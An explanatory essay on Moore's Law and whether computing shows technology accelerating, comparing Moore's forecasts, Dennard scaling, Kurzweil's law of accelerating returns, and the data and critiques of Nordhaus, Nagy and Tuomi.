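# Moore's Law and the Question of Whether Technology Is Accelerating

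## What Moore's Law says and what acceleration would mean

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. It is a law in name only, and Moore told Courtland in *The Law That's Not a Law* (2015) that it was "an observation and a projection".

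The doubling lasted so long and changed so much of ordinary life that many writers treat it as the best evidence that technology as a whole is speeding up. Judging that claim requires clear definitions, because people have used "Moore's Law" for several different trends and "acceleration" for several different kinds of growth.

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Manufacturers make chips in batches. They start with a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon crystal, build the same circuit many times across its surface, and cut it into pieces called dice. Some dice fail because a flaw has ruined a component, and the percentage that work is called the yield.

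By 1965 ordinary integrated circuits had yields comparable with those of single transistors, although a few years earlier low yields had seemed to rule out ever making them profitably. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled that only 10 to 20 percent of transistors came out working in the early 1960s. Critics multiplied the odds for each transistor in a circuit. If each has one chance in five of working, a circuit of eight works 0.2⁸ of the time, or about once in 390,000 tries.

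### Moore's two forecasts

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) made an argument about the cost per component. A simple chip needed much the same silicon and the same package whether it held five components or ten, so adding components lowered the cost of each. Past a certain point, though, extra components made too many chips defective, and the working chips had to cover the cost of the defective ones. Cost per component was therefore lowest for chips of intermediate complexity. The cheapest number of components was 50 in 1965. It had been about ten in 1962, according to *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), where Moore read the figure off his old graph.

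A simple model, cruder than Moore's own curves, shows why the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. Suppose every chip costs the same amount C to make, each component works with probability p, and one bad component ruins the chip. A chip with n components then works with probability pⁿ, and the cost per component on a working chip is C / (n × pⁿ). This cost is lowest when n = −1 / ln p, which is approximately one divided by the failure rate when that rate is small. If one component in fifty fails, the lowest cost per component comes at about fifty components. In this model, doubling that number every year requires halving the failure rate every year. Moore saw no physical barrier to doing so and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed."

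Moore took his rate of growth from the number of components on Fairchild's devices. The series began with a single transistor introduced in 1959, continued through the company's early integrated circuits, and ended with a laboratory device of about 60 components. That is close to 2⁶, or six doublings in six years. Ten more years at the same pace gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so Moore forecast chips with 65,000 components by 1975. He connected this series to the cost curves by reasoning that costs climbed so steeply beyond the cheapest number of components that nobody would sell a chip much more complex than that. The two fit only loosely, because the cheapest number rose from 10 to 50 in three years. That is a doubling every 15 or 16 months, somewhat slower than one a year.

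According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, Moore based his forecast on five data points. That is very little evidence for a thousandfold increase, and Moore told Courtland that he "just did a wild extrapolation". But he checked that the result was possible. Engineers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch.

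Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold rise in complexity that annual doubling implied between 1959 and 1975 into three factors. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the first transistor, and finer lines with narrower gaps between them had raised density about 32-fold. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in design, through better ways of isolating components, tighter layouts, and less wasted silicon.

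Intel's newest memory chip, a charge-coupled device, already packed its active parts side by side, and Moore thought cleverer packing could add at most another factor of four. After that, growth would have to come from bigger chips and finer lines, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore had rounded the doubling time to two years, since a 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years. He later admitted that size and line width had supplied closer to 60 percent of the progress, rather than the half he had assumed. He had also allowed five years for the change to a slower pace, because he knew larger charge-coupled memories were on the way. Those memories turned out to lose data when stray radiation from their own packaging hit them, Intel never sold them, and the slower pace began immediately.

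### One name, several claims

The 1975 forecast changed both the interval and the kind of chip it described. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore had moved from the chip with the cheapest components to the most complex chip that anyone could make. (Tuomi also disputes that the law ever fitted the data.) Later writers changed the claim further, and most settled on an interval of 18 months.

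| Version | What changes | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component double | 1 year |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chip double | 2 years |
| Transistor-count version | Transistors on a chip double | 18 months |
| Density version | Transistors per square inch double | 18 months |
| Processing-power version | The processing power of one chip doubles | 18 months |
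| Computing-power version | The power of whole computers doubles | 18 months |
| Price version | The price of a given amount of computing power halves | 18 months |

Any of these versions can hold while a closely related one fails. If a manufacturer doubles a chip's area without shrinking its components, the transistor count doubles but the density stays the same. If the new chip also costs twice as much, the 1975 version holds, but the cost per transistor is unchanged, and falling cost was the main point in 1965. Processing power also depends on how fast the transistors switch and how well designers use them. A whole computer's power depends on its memory and software too, and its price depends on competition among sellers.

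In 1965 the components counted could be transistors, resistors, diodes or capacitors, but since the mid-1970s people have mostly counted transistors.

The 18-month figure seems to come from Dave House, an Intel executive. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore as recalling that House combined the two-year doubling of transistor counts with the rising speed of transistors and concluded that computer performance would double every 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore added. If performance is the number of transistors times their speed, then the doublings per year of the two add up. House's figure is 1/1.5 doublings of performance a year, of which transistor counts contribute 1/2, leaving 1/6 for speed. Transistor speed would therefore have to double every six years, a gain of about 12 percent a year.

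Small differences in the doubling time matter a good deal. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Equivalently, a quantity that doubles every T years grows by a fraction 2^(1/T) − 1 each year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold | 1.1 trillion-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100-fold | 107 million-fold |
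| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | 1.05 million-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | about 10-fold | about 10,000-fold |

Tuomi remarks that after four decades, it would take 100 million chips from the three-year path to match the transistors on one chip from the one-year path. Saying that Moore's Law has held or died therefore tells a listener little unless the speaker names the quantity and the interval. Specialists know this. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Pat Gelsinger on 'Super Moore's Law,' Making Multi-Billion Dollar Bets*, an analyst asks Intel's then chief executive whether he means transistor density, transistors per dollar, performance for a given power, or some sort of continuing progress. Gelsinger answers that he means a doubling of transistors.

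### Dennard scaling

Transistors give off heat, and a chip with ever more of them would in the end melt. For this reason The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) treats a second rule as something Moore's Law could not have done without over many decades. Moore had seen part of it in 1965, when he noted that a smaller circuit could run faster on the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard's group at IBM worked out the full rule and published it in Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues' *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). (A MOSFET is the kind of transistor that makes up most digital chips.)

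The group had found that when engineers merely shortened a transistor, its gate began to lose control of the current, as Dennard (1981) explained in a memoir of the work. Their solution was to change everything in proportion. They divided every dimension, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by a scaling factor κ. They also divided the voltages by κ and multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities that engineers add to control how the silicon conducts. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the smaller device behaves as the larger one did.

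Current falls by a factor of κ, and so does capacitance, the amount of charge a circuit has to move for each volt. A circuit's switching time is proportional to voltage times capacitance divided by current, so it also falls by κ. Its power is voltage times current, which falls by κ². Its area also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area stays the same.

With κ = 2, four transistors fit where one did, each switches twice as fast on a quarter of the power, and the chip gets no hotter. The same area of silicon therefore delivers eight times as many computing cycles, according to lecture slides for the University of Notre Dame's *CMOS VLSI Design*. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with κ = 5, building one set of transistors to ordinary dimensions and another to the scaled-down design. The smaller set's voltages and currents were about a fifth as large, as predicted, although the group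 attributed the exact match in current partly to luck.

They also listed what would not scale. Thinner wires have more resistance, so a signal takes as long as before to cross a scaled-down wire, even though the transistors at either end are faster. Lowering the voltage does not make a transistor turn off more sharply, which is a problem for circuits that cannot tolerate leaking current.

Dennard scaling explains how so many versions of Moore's Law could share a name without much trouble. While it held, smaller transistors were faster, used less power and were usually cheaper, so a person could track one trend and be roughly right about the others. After it stopped holding in the mid-2000s, the choice of version mattered much more.

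### Three meanings of acceleration

In everyday speech, progress is accelerating if this year brought more of it than last year. This is a weak condition, because a quantity can grow by a larger amount every year while its percentage growth rate falls.

In exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year. The yearly gains therefore grow in proportion to the total, and the doubling time stays constant. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same number, exponential growth appears as a straight line. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself rises, so the doubling time shrinks and the line bends upwards.

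Here are three imaginary chips that start with one million transistors. The figures are in millions.

| Year | Gains rise, percentage falls | Steady two-year doubling | Percentage rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 11 | 16 | 30.9 |
| 10 | 16 | 32 | 92.8 |

The middle column shows Moore's Law in its 1975 form, with the transistor count doubling every two years. The growth rate is 41.4 percent in every one of the ten years. The chip gains 1 million transistors in the first two years and 16 million in the last two because the same rate applies to a larger count. This growth is exponential, not faster than exponential. By the stricter standard, Moore's one revision to his forecast recorded a deceleration, from 100 percent a year to 41 percent.

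The columns are also hard to tell apart at the start. Through year 4 the falling-percentage chip and the steady doubler are identical, and the third chip is only an eighth ahead of them. A short or noisy run of data can fit all three.

Some forms of faster-than-exponential growth would reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 years, so the quantity would double infinitely many times within 20 years. No physical quantity can do that, so the growth must change form before then. Mathematicians call the point where the quantity would become infinite a singularity, and writers about the future have borrowed the word for the moment when technological change outruns human understanding.

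Many of those writers are transhumanists, who want people to use technology to exceed the limits of the human body and mind. They use "transition" to mean a change that gives humans or machines abilities and lifespans far beyond those limits. They looked to chips because transistor counts were a rare case of progress measured over decades, and because machine intelligence seemed to depend on computing power. In the 1970s and 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was already extending Moore's Law into forecasts of intelligent robots.

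## The case that computing shows technology accelerating

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for acceleration. He treats Moore's Law as one episode in a longer trend, the law of accelerating returns, in which advances in technology speed up further advances, so technology grows exponentially and the exponential rate itself rises. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) applies the idea to all of technology and to the biological evolution that came before it. The first steps of life took billions of years, he wrote, and the first human tools took tens of thousands. He wrote that a major technological change took a century or two by 1000 AD and only a few years by 2001.

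Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The figure follows if progress runs at twice that rate in the first decade, four times in the second and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, for a total of 20,460 years. A yearly gain that doubles every ten years is ordinary exponential growth. A bigger problem is that a "year of progress" has no unit, so nobody can check the estimate. So much of the argument rests on computing because progress there can be measured in units.

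### Tools that build better tools

The law depends on two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) describes this happening in the 1980s, when computer designers replaced drafting boards with workstations and automated more and more of their work. The time to bring a new generation to market fell from two years to less than nine months. In the second loop, better computers attract more spending, which pays for faster improvement.

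Kurzweil put both loops into equations in a mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

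This is exponential growth with a constant doubling time of ln 2 / (c₁c₂). In this model, using tools to build better tools is enough to sustain a constant percentage growth rate, but not to raise it.

Kurzweil needed the second loop to make the growth rate itself rise. He let the resources that people devote to computing, N, grow exponentially as c₃e^(c₄t), and made new knowledge proportional to N times V. Knowledge then grows at a yearly rate of c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which also rises exponentially, so Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but knowledge remains finite at every date. He also considered equations in which knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date, but rejected them because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the double exponential matched his data.

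All of the extra acceleration in the model comes from growth in N, the amount people put into computing. If N stopped growing, the model would go back to a constant doubling time.

### Five technologies and a curved line

A common objection to extrapolating exponential growth is that it must eventually exhaust something it depends on. Rabbits in Australia, for example, multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, which he expects to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off. But he argues that when one technology stalls, another takes over, and that the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth.

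He counts five technologies of computing so far:

1. electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 United States census
2. machines built from relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes
3. vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952
4. computers built from separate transistors
5. integrated circuits

Moore's Law describes only the fifth of Kurzweil's computing paradigms, integrated circuits. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits would come next.

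Moravec offered a reason why solutions tend to arrive in time. In the mid-1970s the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, barely longer than the wavelength of the light used to print them, and experienced engineers published many articles warning that the end of miniaturization was near. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but factory engineers, busy perfecting the existing process, had hardly noticed them. Once the need became acute, the industry paid to bring them into production. This is good evidence that a rich industry can extend an S-curve, but weaker evidence that a wholly new technology will be ready when the curve finally flattens, because all of those solutions were improvements to integrated circuits.

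Kurzweil measured the whole chain by plotting how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers. The line curved upwards on a logarithmic chart. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

The slope of a line on such a chart is the growth rate, so wherever the line is twice as steep, the doubling time is half as long. Kurzweil fitted his data with the formula

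log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

where S is calculations per second for $1,000. The slope increases 3.4-fold every century, which means that the growth rate takes about 57 years to double. Working out the formula for particular years gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
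| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11 quadrillion | 0.9 years |

Forecasts depend heavily on whether growth is exponential or faster. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post defending Kurzweil's curve, estimated that price-performance would improve roughly tenfold between 2023 and 2030 if growth is exponential, and closer to a thousandfold if the line keeps bending upward. The post added a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and concluded that it was still on trend. But the card delivered about 80 trillion calculations per second for $1,000, a level that Kurzweil's printed formula reaches in 2016.

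Moravec's *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998) plots a similar series of 150 machines made between 1900 and 1997. It puts the gain at a thousandfold (about ten doublings) from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold (about twenty) from 1940 to 1980, so the doubling time fell from four years to two. It then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. The two series agree well on the postwar decades. Whether the line curves smoothly through the whole century depends on the first forty years, for which the records are much worse.

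### Nordhaus and the break around 1944

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, starting with calculation by hand. He measured the computing power of each in multiples of what a person can do. One unit is roughly the power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several into one index. He used the speed of addition for the early machines, formulas that combine speed with memory and word length for the middle period, and standard sets of test programs for recent computers. Small errors at each link could have added up to a large one. To check the index, a colleague had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By that direct test, the machine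 was 470 billion times as powerful as a person. The linked index gave 410 billion, which is close for a comparison across so many orders of magnitude.

Nordhaus found that the cost of a calculation had fallen about seven-trillion-fold by 2006, with nearly all of the fall coming after the Second World War. Before then, performance had improved by around 3 percent a year, probably no faster than productivity in the economy as a whole. In a statistical search for the year the trend changed, 1944 fitted best, although the years next to it fitted almost as well.

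He also estimated a separate trend for each decade. His percentages are logarithmic rates, on which 69.3 percent means that cost halves every year.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
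| From 1995 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The first figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A huge jump follows, then four decades in which progress slowed, then a second jump around 1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slow 1970s. His figures support a rising growth rate in that the average after 1980 was 64 percent a year, well above the 37 percent of 1945 to 1980. But they look little like a doubling time that shrinks steadily through the century.

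Nordhaus and Moravec disagree most about the years before the Second World War. Moravec estimates a thousandfold gain over hand calculation by 1940, but Nordhaus puts the best prewar machines at 10 to 100 times the speed of a person, and the ordinary mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps ten times. Some of his evidence comes from tests at the time. In 1909 the calculator maker Burroughs timed a clerk adding a column of figures and found that its machine made him six times as fast. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four rounds out of five.

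Nordhaus warned that his own prewar figures were subject to large errors. He had reasonably reliable prices and performance for only 12 devices from before 1940, and published estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. An error of that size would narrow the gap between his estimates and Moravec's but not close it. If Nordhaus is right, the early part of Kurzweil's curve is too steep, and the most important event in the history of computing was a single switch from mechanical to electronic machines. *Transcending Moore's Law (2009)*, an essay by a venture investor who shares Kurzweil's view, maintains that the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend, but the largest change in Nordhaus's data falls in the middle of the Second World War.

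Nordhaus's figures also raise a problem for Kurzweil's explanation. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to the resources devoted to computing. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000. If that share is a fair guide to resources, the growth rate should have risen at least 23-fold, but Kurzweil's own formula implies that it only doubled over those years. Spending probably helped, but each extra dollar seems to have added much less to the growth rate than the model assumes.

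The idea that new technologies take over from old ones also only partly fits the record. The switch to electronics matches it well. But the fastest decade, 1985 to 1995, came without a change of technology, as manufacturers improved microprocessors descended from one that Intel introduced in 1971. The slowest postwar decade was 1975 to 1985, while microprocessors were still replacing earlier designs. A defender of Kurzweil could reply that an S-curve should look like this, with a slow start and then a steep middle.

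### Six series of records

Nordhaus studied computation alone. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested whether growth was exponential in three kinds of information technology: storing, sending, and calculating with data. For each, they tracked one measure of performance and one of performance per dollar, giving six series, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. They kept only machines that set a new record, so the choice of ordinary machines could not affect the result.

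The group fitted each series with a family of curves that have a shape parameter, λ. At λ = 0 the curve is an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time falls by 0.693 × |λ| years every year until it reaches zero, at which point the quantity would become infinite. With λ = −0.05, for example, a doubling time of two years would reach zero in about 58 years. Records set close together in time tend to lie on the same side of the trend, and the fit allowed for this.

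λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin in all six series, so Nagy and his colleagues could reject a constant doubling time for each. This is the best statistical support Kurzweil's side has. The dates at which the curves would reach infinity were far too uncertain to be meaningful.

They then fitted two other curves to the same data, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a single break. They compared the fits using a score that rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the first family of curves in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than that family in four. The differences were too small to establish which curve describes the data best.

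This leaves the main question open, because a series with one sudden jump fails a test for constant growth, and so does one that speeds up continuously. Someone who believes in a single break in the 1940s can accept every result in the paper. Nagy and colleagues were also wary of the single-break model. They argued that once an analyst allows one break, nothing rules out another, so the model is a poor guide to the future. They tested every curve only on the data used to fit it.

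Other researchers read the long record as steady growth. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites Nordhaus among studies in which individual technologies improve by a constant percentage each year, and treats S-curves as short stretches of longer, noisy exponentials. On this view, as on Kurzweil's, progress can continue after an apparent levelling off, but the view does not include his claim that the rate of improvement rises.

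### Are the milestones chosen in hindsight?

One objection to Kurzweil's timeline of cells, tools and the World Wide Web is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose someone picks milestones from about 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Progress appears to speed up tenfold at every step, but only because of how the milestones were chosen. A scholar who made the same kind of list in 1500 would have found events crowding together just before 1500.

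The complaint is serious for the timeline, since nobody has a common measure for the importance of DNA and the Web, but it is much weaker against the computing series. Nordhaus included every device for which he could find basic data on price and performance, and Nagy and his colleagues followed a fixed rule about records. They also let an algorithm choose where to place the break in each series, because picking segments by eye makes it easy to support any story. Kurzweil's selection of 49 famous machines is more open to doubt, but larger samples confirm that growth was much faster after the war than before it.

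Choosing computing as the example still introduces hindsight. Nordhaus found no other good or service in the historical record whose productivity had risen nearly as much. The price of electricity fell by 6 percent a year relative to wages in the half-century after it came into use, while the price of computing power fell by 47 percent a year in the six decades after the Second World War. The fastest-improving product on record shows how fast technology can improve, which may be much faster than it usually does.

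### Kurzweil's restatement in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still argues that each generation of tools helps create the next and that new technologies will succeed the transistor. He also keeps 2045 as the approximate date of the Singularity, by which he means the point when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times. He introduces the law of accelerating returns more narrowly than in 2001, saying that information technologies such as computing become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design.

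The main chart has also changed. It begins in 1939, to keep the machines comparable, and Kurzweil describes its path on a logarithmic scale as "a roughly straight line", which implies a nearly constant doubling time. The 1939 start also leaves out most of the period in which Nordhaus found hardly any progress, although Kurzweil says rough figures for electromechanical devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s.

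He also writes that in the early 2020s the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". An exponential curve has no such part; where it appears to bend on an ordinary chart depends on the scale of the axis.

Kurzweil's new figures can be used to check the old claim. He reports that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 11,200-fold since 2005 and about 1.6 trillion-fold since 1959. If both comparisons end in 2023, as his chart does, the doubling time averaged 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and 16 months after that. He also gives the 16-month figure in the text. Growth was therefore faster after 2005 than its average over the earlier period, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. His 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, roughly 20 times what he now reports.

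## The case that Moore's Law never fitted the data well

Kurzweil's argument takes the chip industry's record of doubling as given. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who had worked at Nokia's research centre until 2001, examined that record and wrote in 2002 that Moore's Law "never was valid" as a description of it. Kurzweil published a reply on his website the following year, and KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that the two would debate the issue at the Accelerating Change conference.

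Tuomi objected that people picked the version of Moore's Law, the chips and the dates in hindsight, then presented the resulting straight line as a law. He did not deny that chips had improved enormously.

### Intel's transistor counts

Tuomi's simplest test starts with Intel's first microprocessor (a chip that holds a computer's central processor), the 4004 of 1971, which had 2,250 transistors. Doubling that number at a fixed interval predicts the transistor count for every later year.

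| Chip | Actual transistors | 18-month rule | Two-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium II, 1997 | 7.5 million | 372 million | 18 million |
| Pentium 4, 2000 | 42 million | 1.49 billion | 52 million |

The 18-month rule does not describe Intel's processors. By 2000 its prediction is too high by more than 1.4 billion transistors, about 35 times the real number. Moore's own two-year rule fits much better. Its error is 10 million transistors, a difference that a chip on that path would make up in under eight months. From the 4004 to the Pentium 4, the transistor count doubled every 24.5 months on average.

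Progress in between was uneven. In 1997 the Pentium II was more than two and a half years behind the path of doubling every two years. When Tuomi fitted separate trends to the processors in Intel's reference guide, he got doubling times of about 22 months for the first decade, 33 months for the period after the 80386 family arrived, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

These figures overstate the slowdown. Tuomi chose where each period began, and he included every model, so cheap and late versions of a chip lower the trend. His end points for the middle period, 275,000 transistors in 1988 and 1.4 million at the end of 1992, imply a doubling every 20 to 25 months rather than every 33. The 54-month trend also leaves out the jump to the Pentium 4.

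He had a good explanation for the jump, though. Most of the Pentium 4's transistors were in its cache, a small, fast memory that holds data the processor is likely to need soon. Memory consists of one simple circuit repeated many times, so it packs more tightly than the circuits that calculate. Intel first put cache on the processor chip with the 486. In 1998 it sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later it sold a version with 19 million, with all the added transistors used for memory. Under the two-year rule, that increase would have taken about 32 months.

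Counting cache transistors is consistent with Moore's Law as Moore stated it, since his own 1975 analysis included a memory chip. But it makes transistor counts an unreliable measure of processing power, because a processor whose count has doubled through extra cache does not calculate twice as fast.

### Which chips, and which dates

A chip can also be dated in more than one way. Customers could buy 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but Tuomi thought the chip might belong in 1983 if dated by the number shipped. If the number of components doubles every two years, a seven-year difference changes the expected number by a factor of about 11. Intel announced its Itanium processor in 1994, planned to sell it in 1997 and delivered it in 2001.

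Dating every chip by the same stage of its life gives roughly the right slope, but mixing the stages can change the result greatly. Suppose a series contains ten doublings over 20 years, for a doubling time of 24 months. Dating only the first chip seven years later shortens the series to 13 years and the doubling time to about 16 months. Dating only the last chip seven years later lengthens the series to 27 years and the doubling time to about 32 months. Tuomi complained that most charts of Moore's Law include no explanation of how the chips were dated.

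How well Moore's Law fits also depends on which chips are plotted, because the most complex chip that anyone can make may improve steadily in years when the chips people buy do not. Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, because no product of those years came near the complexity that factories could achieve. Moore explained this in 1979, when he described his line as a limit and showed that most Intel chips of 1977 and 1978 fell below it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. By then Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with him, had reprinted the graph in *Science*, labelled only as circuit complexity against time of introduction, so a reader could easily take it for a record of typical chips.

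### Speed and price

The 18-month interval originally described performance, and Tuomi doubted that version too. He argued that clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes per second, had risen too slowly in the 1980s to turn a two-year doubling of transistors into an 18-month doubling of performance. This is inconsistent with his own figures. He reports that the clock speed of desktop computers rose about fourfold in the first decade of his data, which is a doubling every five years, or 0.2 doublings a year. Adding the 0.5 doublings a year from transistor counts gives 0.7 doublings of performance a year, or one every 17 months.

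The claim that processor performance doubles every 18 months rests on a weak assumption, that performance equals transistors times clock speed. Intel's ratings of its processors, in millions of instructions per second, rose about tenfold in ten years, while an 18-month doubling would have raised them a hundredfold. The ratings did not rise for three and a half years after 1982.

Tuomi did not trust these ratings either. The 8088, an early PC processor, needed an average of 12 clock cycles per instruction, while the processors of 2002 could carry out three or more instructions per cycle. One instruction can also handle far more data than another. Manufacturers later turned to standard test programs, but some tuned their software to do well on them. Tuomi concluded that there was no well-defined evidence for exponential growth in computing power.

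That conclusion was too strong even in 2002. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) had already found that computer performance grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 19 months. The popular 18-month figure was close to this long-run average for computers in general, although the average includes the large jump in performance from mechanical to electronic machines.

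Tuomi's last test was of prices. The typical desktop computer cost about as much in 1999 as in 1978 but was far better, so economists estimate a quality-adjusted price. They can do this by comparing models that differ in one feature. Suppose a computer with a 100-megahertz processor costs $500 more than an otherwise similar one with a 60-megahertz processor. If the faster computer now sells for what the slower one cost a year ago, buyers get a $500 improvement at no extra charge.

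Tuomi took such estimates from several economists and converted each yearly price fall into the time the price takes to halve. He used the wrong formula, which affects his conclusion. His formula, ln 2 / ln(1 + g), gives the doubling time for something that grows at a yearly rate g. A price that drops by a fraction d each year halves in ln 2 / −ln(1 − d) years. In his exchange with Kurzweil, he turned a yearly fall of 32 percent into a halving time of 30 months. But a $100 item that gets 32 percent cheaper every year costs $68 after one year and about $46 after two, reaching $50 in just under 22 months.

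The same error runs through the halving times in his 2002 paper:

| Quality-adjusted price | Yearly fall | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

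The first three rows come from the economists Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, and the last from Ariel Pakes. A price that halves every 18 months falls by 37 percent a year. Tuomi was therefore right that computer prices fell much more slowly than this before 1989, and in the early 1990s they fell slightly more slowly. For the late 1990s, Berndt and his colleagues' figures show prices falling faster than 37 percent a year, while Pakes's show them falling much more slowly than that.

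That last disagreement is a serious problem for both sides. The two estimates cover nearly the same years and the same kind of product, but one implies a halving time almost three times as long as the other. Other methods that Pakes compared gave results ranging from a yearly fall of more than 30 percent to a rise in price. Tuomi's fallback position, that nobody knew how to measure quality-adjusted computer prices properly, is better supported than his claim that they had fallen too slowly.

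### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied that Tuomi's own trend lines show exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every 22, 33 or 54 months is growing exponentially, so three such trends in a row cannot show that exponential growth is an illusion. He is right, and this refutes the broad claim that semiconductors did not grow exponentially. The argument gives less support to Kurzweil's own law of accelerating returns, which requires the doubling time to get shorter, because in Tuomi's fits it gets longer with each period.

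Kurzweil also argued that component counts were the wrong measure, because what matters is how much computation a given sum of money buys. This switched from one version of Moore's Law to another, but he had already based his case on price-performance in 2001, a year before Tuomi's paper appeared. Defending price-performance does not refute Tuomi's result about Intel's transistor counts.

Kurzweil cited as evidence the average cost of a transistor, which halved every 1.6 years between 1968 and 2002. This fall of 35 percent a year made a transistor about 2.5 million times cheaper over the 34 years. Halving every two years would have made it only about 130,000 times cheaper.

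Chip prices that Tuomi himself cites fell at a similar pace for much of this period, if the yearly falls are correctly converted to halving times. The price index for memory chips fell by 41 percent a year in the late 1970s and 37 percent a year in the early 1980s, equivalent to halving every 16 and 18 months. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 35 percent a year from 1985 to 1996, halving every 19 months. But the pace was uneven. Memory prices fell by only about 19 percent a year from 1986 to 1996, and the yearly fall for microprocessors ranged from 12 percent in 1988 to 66 percent in 1995.

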